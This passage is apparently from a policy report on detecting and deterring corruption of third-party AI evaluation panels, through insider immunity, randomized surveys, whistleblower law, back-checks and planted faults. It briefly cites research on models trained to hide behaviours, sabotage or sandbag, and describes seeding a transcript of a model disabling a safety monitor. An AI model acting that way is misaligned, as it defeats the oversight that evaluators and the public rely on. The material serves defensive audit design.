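
If only the first reporter gets immunity, a complicit member who waits for a matching complaint might lose it to a colleague who goes straight to the police. To prevent this, the escrow can record when each complaint arrives, and the authorities can agree to treat that as the date of the report. Competition authorities already let companies reserve a place in the queue for immunity while they collect evidence.

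### Surveys with random errors

An appointing body could also ask every panel member whether anyone has offered them a bribe or threatened them. Few people would answer yes if the developer might see the results. A computer can protect them by randomly changing some answers from no to yes, so that a recorded yes does not prove that the person gave that answer.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried this with workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. When they asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. When the survey randomly recorded some answers as complaints, these estimated rates nearly quadrupled and reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%.

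Suppose the panel of five takes such a survey, and the computer turns 20% of the "no" answers into "yes". The developer believes there is a 10% chance that any given member would complain. If it sees a yes beside one member's name, the chance that she really gave that answer is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

So if the developer punishes her, there is a 64% chance that she kept quiet. As with random investigations, this makes threats less useful.

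The errors that protect the members also make the results hard to use. Even if all five answered no, there would be a 26% chance that the computer would record at least two complaints. A regulator could learn more by surveying 200 evaluators across the field. If none of them had anything to report, the regulator would expect about 40 recorded complaints. If it got 56, it could estimate the share of evaluators with something to report as (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 10%. It would know that evaluators had a problem but not which panel to investigate.

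Anonymity can fail here too if all five answers come back as yes. The chance that the computer produced this by itself is only 0.03%, so the developer can conclude that somebody complained. Repeated surveys are more dangerous if the computer chooses afresh each time, because a member whose answer is yes in six monthly surveys in a row has almost certainly complained. The computer should decide once for each person and question, then reuse that decision in every later survey.

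A survey also cannot get a report from a member who is content with her bribe. Those most likely to report are people who refused an offer, received a threat or regret what they did.

### Whether bribing an evaluator is a crime

Immunity is useful only to insiders who would otherwise face punishment, as they usually would in Britain. The Bribery Act 2010 prohibits offering or accepting an advantage in return for improperly carrying out a business activity that people expect to be done impartially or in good faith. An outside evaluation of an AI system would almost certainly qualify. The advantage need not be money, so a job or early access to a model could be a bribe. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, and a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery by people acting for it.

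American law has more gaps. The main federal bribery law covers bribery of public officials, so it would apply to staff of the US government's evaluation institute but not to METR's. No general federal law bans bribery between private parties. Federal prosecutors can instead use the law on "honest services" fraud, which covers some private bribes and kickbacks, or the Travel Act, which makes it a federal crime to use interstate travel or communications for bribery that breaks state law.

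Most states have laws against commercial bribery, but many of these protect employers from disloyal staff. California's law, for example, applies when an employee corruptly takes more than $250 from an outsider without the employer's knowledge or consent. It might cover a tester who secretly took a developer's money, but it might not apply if the head of the testing organisation approved the payment, even though the public had received a false report.

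The Model Penal Code, a set of criminal laws that legal scholars drafted for states to adopt, has a rule that fits better. The rule makes it an offence for people who present themselves to the public as disinterested judges of goods or services to take a benefit for changing their judgement. New Jersey has adopted a version of it. A state that wanted to protect AI evaluation could adopt a version that names AI evaluators.

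Until then, an appointing body can fill part of the gap by contract. The contract can require each organisation and each person on the team to refuse benefits from the developer, and penalise breaches with repayment of the fee and a ban from future panels. It can also state that the evaluator works for the appointing body, which would make it harder to argue that a payment approved by the evaluator's director was lawful. The body can waive its own penalties for a member who confesses, but it cannot promise immunity from prosecution, so it should agree a procedure with prosecutors in advance.

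### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

A law may protect a developer's employees who report a danger but not a third-party evaluator who reports the same danger. The table compares three laws.

| Law | Developer's employees | Evaluator's staff |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Not covered |
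| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules | Covered | Probably covered, since it includes contractors and their staff |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Covered, including former employees | Independent contractors covered; employees of a separate organisation less clear |

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing covered employees who report a serious danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who learned that a developer had bribed a panel might be able to use these protections if the developer then misled the public about a catastrophic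 risk.

Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors and some unpaid advisers, but the final law dropped them. California's general employment law gives METR's staff some protection if METR punishes them for reporting a crime, but it does not stop a developer from ending METR's access.

The European rules offer evaluators more protection. They cover people who learn of a breach through their work, including people who work for contractors and suppliers, and they also cover organisations connected with the person who reports. They forbid retaliation such as blacklisting and cancelling a contract early, the threats an evaluator is most likely to face. The European AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and it is uncertain how much the rules would help an American evaluator working at an American company's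 offices.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or a failure to respond to a serious danger, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. It would cover a specialist whom a developer hired directly as a contractor, but might not cover an employee of a nonprofit that takes no money from the developer, even though she may see more than the contractor does. Congress could settle this by adding the staff of third-party evaluators to the bill's definition of who is covered.

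Since 2016, federal law has protected both groups from liability under trade secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection includes evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements, but it does not cover disclosures to journalists or other evaluators.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

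OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell why a company has punished someone. None of the three reported a bribe, but the dispute concerns what a developer's employees may tell its outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni says he was also involved in investigating it. Wang had helped organise support for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. All three say they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make it harder for people to follow a model's reasoning.

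On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this kind. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside researcher on the messaging app Signal. Balesni says investigators identified the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help read the logs from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired all three about a week later, in separate meetings held at the same time.

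OpenAI maintains that it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express (2026), it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that using Signal was against its rules but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

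The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on model design with Greenblatt, but says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with him and that he had removed company secrets first.

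OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

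Several important facts remain unknown:

- OpenAI has described a "pattern of misconduct", in words quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.
- Nobody has established publicly who leaked the story about Astra. Greenblatt denies that he did.
- The disappearing messages might have shown who was right. People use them to hide leaks, but Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and their use alone doesn't show what anyone wrote.
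- It is not known whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers might have broken a real rule that the company would have overlooked in somebody else. Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but he accepts that the company may have legal or ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

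The dismissals could frighten other employees regardless of who is right, because those employees do not know which conversations led to the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni both say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang fears that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These are the researchers' own reports, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. A survey that deliberately adds random errors to the answers would suit the question well.

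In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. With clear rules, employees would know what they could say, and the company could punish a real leak without seeming to punish honesty.

SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if their jobs made them covered employees. It protects reports to officials, superiors and certain colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. The attorney general, who may receive such reports, has shown he is willing to act against OpenAI. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November 2026 over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

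### Which employees evaluators may speak to

Evaluators need to hear from the people who did the work as well as read a company's documents, because the documents cover only what the company wrote down. METR based its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report partly on interviews with key employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

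According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI, except on a few protected subjects. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reports. Employees may say less if their manager is in the room or reads the notes afterwards.

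OpenAI's rules are stricter. According to UA.News, Apollo Research may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the authorised list.

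Some control is reasonable, since an engineer who doesn't know what an evaluator is allowed to see could accidentally reveal a trade secret. But the rule on unapproved employees would stop most people from reporting misconduct. Suppose an engineer knows that a manager has offered one of Apollo's testers a job in return for a softer report. If she approaches another member of Apollo's team, that person must tell OpenAI before hearing the details. OpenAI would then know who she was, and the manager might find out too. She would do better to go to the attorney general or a lawyer, but she may not know that she can.

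The restrictions could also weaken the evaluation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

An appointing body could write a better rule into the access agreement. Any employee would be free to speak to an evaluator about safety or misconduct, except for a short written list of protected subjects. The evaluator would keep the records of these conversations, so nobody would need to use a private phone or disappearing messages. A developer that dismissed someone who had spoken to an evaluator would have to give the appointing body its reasons and evidence within ten working days. The body could examine them in confidence to protect the employee's privacy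 and any real secrets.

Evaluators could also interview employees at random to hide which ones had asked to talk. If they interviewed 20 people each quarter, 18 chosen by lottery and two who had come forward, a developer that saw the list would have only a one-in-ten chance of being right if it guessed that a particular person on it had come forward. The evaluators would also have to keep the two employees' information out of the report until they had confirmed it from another source. If only three people in the company knew about the job offer, the lottery would do little to hide which of them had talked.

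## Checking whether a panel has been compromised

Even without reports from insiders, an appointing body can look for signs of a corrupt deal in the panel's work. The cheapest check is to read the records it already holds. Having a second team repeat some of the tests, or planting known faults to see whether the panel reports them, costs more. All of these checks sometimes cast suspicion on honest evaluators. The body should read every panel's records, and save the more expensive checks for panels whose records look odd and for a random sample of the rest.

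### Reading the records

The table lists four signs to look for. Each has an innocent explanation that the appointing body should rule out before it suspects anyone.

| Sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A finding softened after contact with the developer | Successive drafts, and the dates of calls and meetings | The developer corrected a mistake |
| An unexplained reversal | The member's sealed finding and its final vote | A colleague's evidence changed the member's mind |
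| A missing dissent | Members' own notes and the joint report | The members settled the point before they voted |
| Scores that agree too closely | Each team's raw results | The teams analysed the same test runs |

On the fictional Heron panel, Larkfield objected to gaps in monitoring, while Northgate voted to clear the model. Suppose Northgate had raised the same objection in its sealed finding, then dropped it two days after a call with the developer. The appointing body should ask what Northgate learned on the call and check any logs the developer sent. If the developer only gave a general assurance, Northgate may have taken a bribe or just been too trusting.

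Close agreement is easier to measure. If two teams each run a test 100 times on a model that hides its abilities in 30% of runs, chance variation means they should count exactly the same number of those runs only about 6% of the time. Identical counts on five such tests would happen by luck about once in a million times. In that case, one team probably copied the other, or both used the same set of runs, which is only a problem if they claimed to have worked separately.

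### How statistics exposed match-fixing in sumo

In *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), Duggan and Levitt looked for collusion in more than 32,000 bouts between Japan's top sumo wrestlers from 1989 to 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. An eighth win gives him a winning record and is worth about 11 places in the rankings, while any other win is worth about three. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses has much more to gain from winning than an opponent with eight wins has to lose, so both could profit from a deal.

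12.2% of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight, whereas both figures would be 19.6% if every bout were a coin toss. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

These wrestlers might simply have tried harder. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked for patterns that extra effort would not explain:

- The next time the same two wrestlers met, the one who had won the crucial bout did about 10 percentage points worse than in their surrounding matches, as if he were returning a favour. After that, their results went back to normal.
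- The extra wins disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were covering allegations of match-fixing.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. The 14 did no better in crucial bouts than in ordinary ones.

Together these patterns are strong evidence that wrestlers fixed bouts, but they do not show which ones. If fixing explains all the extra wins, about half of the crucial bouts on the last day were fixed. Out of 100 such bouts, the wrestler who needed the win would win all 50 fixed ones and about 25 of the 50 honest ones. About a third of the winners would be innocent, and nobody could identify them from the results alone.

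An appointing body could use the same method. It would identify in advance where a false result would most help a developer, look for too many convenient results there, and compare them with results that nobody had a reason to falsify. For example, it could check whether danger scores cluster just below the level at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards, as pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. But a panel might produce only three verdicts a year, so the body would need a register of individual test results from many panels over several years.

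Even a fairly reliable sign of corruption will mostly pick out honest panels if corruption is rare. Suppose 10 out of 200 panels are corrupt, and a suspicious pattern appears in 60% of corrupt panels and 10% of honest ones. The pattern will appear in six corrupt panels and 19 honest ones, so a panel that shows it has only a 24% chance of being corrupt. That is nearly five times the average risk and a good reason to investigate, but it would be wrong to punish anyone because of the pattern alone.

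### Repeating tests with a second team

In a back-check, a second team repeats part of the evaluation. This works best if the first team and the developer know that it may happen but cannot find out who will do it or which tests they will repeat. Otherwise the developer could bribe the second team too, or the two teams could agree on which figures to report.

The appointing body chooses which tests to repeat only after the first team has handed in its raw results. The second team works without seeing the first team's results. It also needs the same version of the model, so the developer has to save a copy at the start and keep it available.

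The second team is hard to hide in a field of a few dozen organisations, and staff would notice if it visited the developer's offices. It could instead use the saved model through an account that the appointing body owns and several organisations share, or reanalyse copies of the logs elsewhere.

If the first team falsified five of its 50 tests and the second team repeats ten at random, the second team has a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. If the first team falsified only one, the chance falls to 20%. A bribed team may need to falsify only the test that decides the verdict, so the second team should always repeat the most important tests and choose the rest at random.

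Honest results will also differ a little. If the first team saw a model deceive its user in 2 runs out of 100 and the second team saw it in 5, chance could easily explain the gap, but it could not explain a gap between 2 and 30. Before it sees the results, the appointing body should decide how large a gap it will accept, because afterwards it might be tempted to excuse an evaluator it likes.

A back-check can't expose tests that the first team deliberately skipped, so the second team should have a few extra days to run tests of its own choice.

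### Planting known faults

The appointing body can also plant faults in the material the panel is examining. For example, it could slip into thousands of genuine logs a transcript in which a model switches off a safety monitor. An honest panel should report most of these faults, while a panel that has agreed to overlook problems should report fewer.

Suppose the body plants ten faults, and an honest panel reports each with probability 0.8 and a compromised one with probability 0.3. The table shows how often an honest panel would fail and a compromised one would pass under three pass marks, assuming each fault is reported independently of the others.

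| Reports needed to pass | Honest panels that fail | Compromised panels that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.6% | 15% |
| 6 of 10 | 3% | 5% |
| 7 of 10 | 12% | 1% |

Six is a reasonable compromise. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 11, both errors would be rarer, at about 0.3% and 2%, but the panel would spend more of its time on problems that aren't real.

A failed test is stronger evidence of compromise than an odd pattern in the records, but it isn't proof. If 5% of panels are compromised and the pass mark is six out of ten, about 40% of the panels that fail will be honest.

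These figures also depend on the 0.8, which the body has to measure. Researchers have already planted faults in AI models and had others search for them, so seeding is feasible, but the results varied widely. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an openly available model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, 58% with the most useful extra tool, and 87% with that tool on the group of models that were easiest to investigate.

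People have had mixed results too. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners in which some models had learned to do badly on tests on purpose. Although the searching team had no reason to cheat, it misjudged most of the models it examined and wrongly suspected harmless ones with odd habits.

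If honest panels found each fault only 58% of the time, 42% of them would fail the test with a pass mark of six. Before testing a panel, the appointing body should therefore give the same faults to a team with no ties to the developer and see how many it finds. The test should also include some harmless oddities, because otherwise a panel could pass by reporting everything unusual as a fault.

The main weakness of seeding is that a compromised panel might recognise the planted faults. It could then report all ten, hide the real ones and get a perfect score. Artificial transcripts may stand out because of their dates, formatting or style. The developer might also know the list, since planting a fault in its unreleased model requires its help. It is safer for the appointing body to plant faults in copies of logs after the developer has handed them over, and to base them on real faults from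 older models. Evaluators could also search a different model with planted faults, but a panel bribed to protect one developer would have no reason to hide faults there.

Real and planted faults can look alike. From 2020, an American intelligence research programme had several teams search AI models for planted "Trojans", hidden weaknesses that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that models can also develop such weaknesses on their own when they learn false shortcuts from their training data. So if a panel reports a fault that isn't on the body's list, the body should investigate it rather than count it as a false alarm. After the panel submits its findings, the body should reveal which faults it planted, so that nobody votes against a system because of them.

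### Agreement without collusion

Several honest evaluators can miss the same fault because they rely on the same test set or the same AI model. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander propose scoring an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components its AI tools share with the system under audit, and how hard the evidence would be to alter. The lowest score becomes the overall grade. An auditor that a public body appoints and pays might score 3 on control, but if it used the developer's own model to read the logs, it would probably score 0 on shared components, and therefore 0 overall.

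They also estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth. If there are *n* evaluators and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between evaluators' misses is 0, they miss faults independently, and if it is 1, they always miss the same faults. At 0.5, three evaluators are worth 1.5 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

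Using different tools doesn't completely remove the problem, because some tasks are hard for everyone. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than independent programs would have. A high grade also doesn't rule out bribery, because the grading assumes that the people involved have no secret deals.

To tell a shared blind spot from collusion, an appointing body can read the teams' working notes. If nobody opened the relevant transcript, they probably missed the fault, but if a tester marked it as serious and it then disappeared from the report, somebody has to explain why. The body can also give the evaluators a different tool and let them try again. Honest evaluators might then find the fault themselves, although corrupt ones could pretend to have just found it.

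Comparing a panel's mistakes across developers may be the best way to tell bribery from a blind spot. A blind spot should cause similar mistakes whoever built the model, while bribed evaluators have a reason to make more mistakes on models from the developer that pays them. Suppose a panel misses about 30% of planted faults when it evaluates models from three developers, but 70% for a fourth. The fourth developer's faults may have been harder to find, so another team should test that before anyone accuses the panel. If the panel does have a blind spot, it needs different tools or additional members who use different ones.

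### Who checks the checkers

The people who carry out back-checks can be corrupted too. This happened between 2015 and 2017 at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator that inspects accounting firms' audits. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The PCAOB keeps its choice of audits secret until shortly before an inspection, so that firms can't tidy up their files. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, had done badly in these inspections. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts the firm admitted, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013.

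In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. He brought with him the confidential list of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Sweet testified that a senior colleague told him to remember where his pay came from. Cynthia Holder, a friend who still worked at the PCAOB, sent him a confidential document while he was recommending her for a job at KPMG, and the firm hired her that summer.

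In March 2016 another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, who had just missed a promotion, read Holder the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but auditors had 45 days to put the files behind their reports in order, so KPMG could still edit them. KPMG staff reviewed the files of seven banks and proposed changes. In January 2017 Wada passed on a preliminary list for that year. At the same time he gave Holder his CV and asked her to help him get a job at KPMG, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former PCAOB Employee Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information* (2019).

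The scheme ended because of a KPMG partner who received an early warning that the PCAOB would inspect one of her audits. She suspected a leak and told her supervisor, and KPMG reported it to the PCAOB.

The results of the 2016 inspections had impressed the PCAOB. It had no criticisms of how KPMG checked banks' general provisions for bad loans, an earlier weakness, and it considered two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed especially good. After it learned of the leak, it did not publish the results and inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks. Six of those audits had deficiencies in how the auditors checked provisions for bad loans.

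KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicitly using PCAOB data and for widespread cheating in its internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the firm's former vice chair of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved.

The criminal cases ultimately failed. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner of wire fraud, and the judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison. But a later ruling in another case narrowed what counts as "property" under the fraud law. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not shown the PCAOB's information to be property, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). The court also threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, including Sweet and Holder, although Holder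 had already served eight months in prison, as Bloomberg Government reported in *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

A leaked list of back-checks might not count as property either, so the contracts of everyone who handles such a list should forbid leaking it and set a penalty. These people should also have to wait as long as evaluators do before working for a developer, since the hope of a job at KPMG seems to have mattered more than cash.

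Having the first team hand in sealed results also makes advance notice of a back-check much less useful, because the team can no longer change its work. The 2016 list was valuable to KPMG because it could still change its files. KPMG has since adopted a similar safeguard and now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report. An appointing body can also put a different false entry in each person's copy of the list. If a developer starts preparing for a back-check that appears in only one copy, the body knows whom to question first.

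Somebody could bribe the appointing body's own staff, and any extra layer of checkers could be bribed too. One remedy is to have one organisation draw the sample, another repeat the tests and a third compare the results. A developer would then have to corrupt all three, and any of them could report the attempt. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public studies of audit quality, which would help outsiders notice anything the official checkers had missed.

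### What to do about a suspicion

The appointing body should copy the records before it tells anyone about its suspicion. When KPMG investigated the exam cheating, one partner deleted text messages after the firm had told him to preserve documents. According to the SEC, he also encouraged a colleague to delete his copies and say it was an accident. For an AI panel, the body would need drafts, logs, payment records, messages with the developer and the saved copy of the model. The original contracts have to grant the right to copy all of this, because a panel under suspicion is unlikely to agree to it.

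When the records show an odd pattern, the body usually asks the member to explain it. A serious mismatch in a back-check is enough to suspend the verdict. The body then tells regulators, customers and the public not to rely on the verdict for now, without accusing anyone. A launch that depends on the panel's clearance has to wait. If the system is already in use, the developer may need to restrict its riskiest abilities. A voluntary scheme can't force a developer to do either, but the body can still publicly withdraw its clearance.

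A competitor might make a false accusation to delay a launch, so the suspension should end after a fixed time, such as 30 days, unless the body publishes its reasons for extending it.

Meanwhile, a new panel repeats the evaluation on the saved copy of the model. Its members should share no major donor or employer with the first panel, use different tools where they can, and submit their own conclusions before reading the first panel's. Their verdict replaces the old one, but it doesn't show whether anyone was corrupt, because the first panel may have made an honest mistake or taken money to clear a system that was safe anyway.

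People who did not appoint the panel and do not depend on the developer should decide whether the panel has been compromised, so that no body investigates itself, as amateur boxing's governing body did after the 2016 Rio Olympics. Each accused member should see the allegation and the evidence, except anything that would identify an informant, and have perhaps ten working days to reply with a lawyer's help. The developer should have the same chance to correct factual errors. The offer of immunity should remain open during this time.

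Finally, the body publishes what it found, which verdict now stands, and which of the members' earlier evaluations it will re-examine. If it could not establish what happened, it should say so. If it clears the evaluators, it should announce this as prominently as it announced the suspension, because a small nonprofit could lose its donors over a mistaken suspicion.
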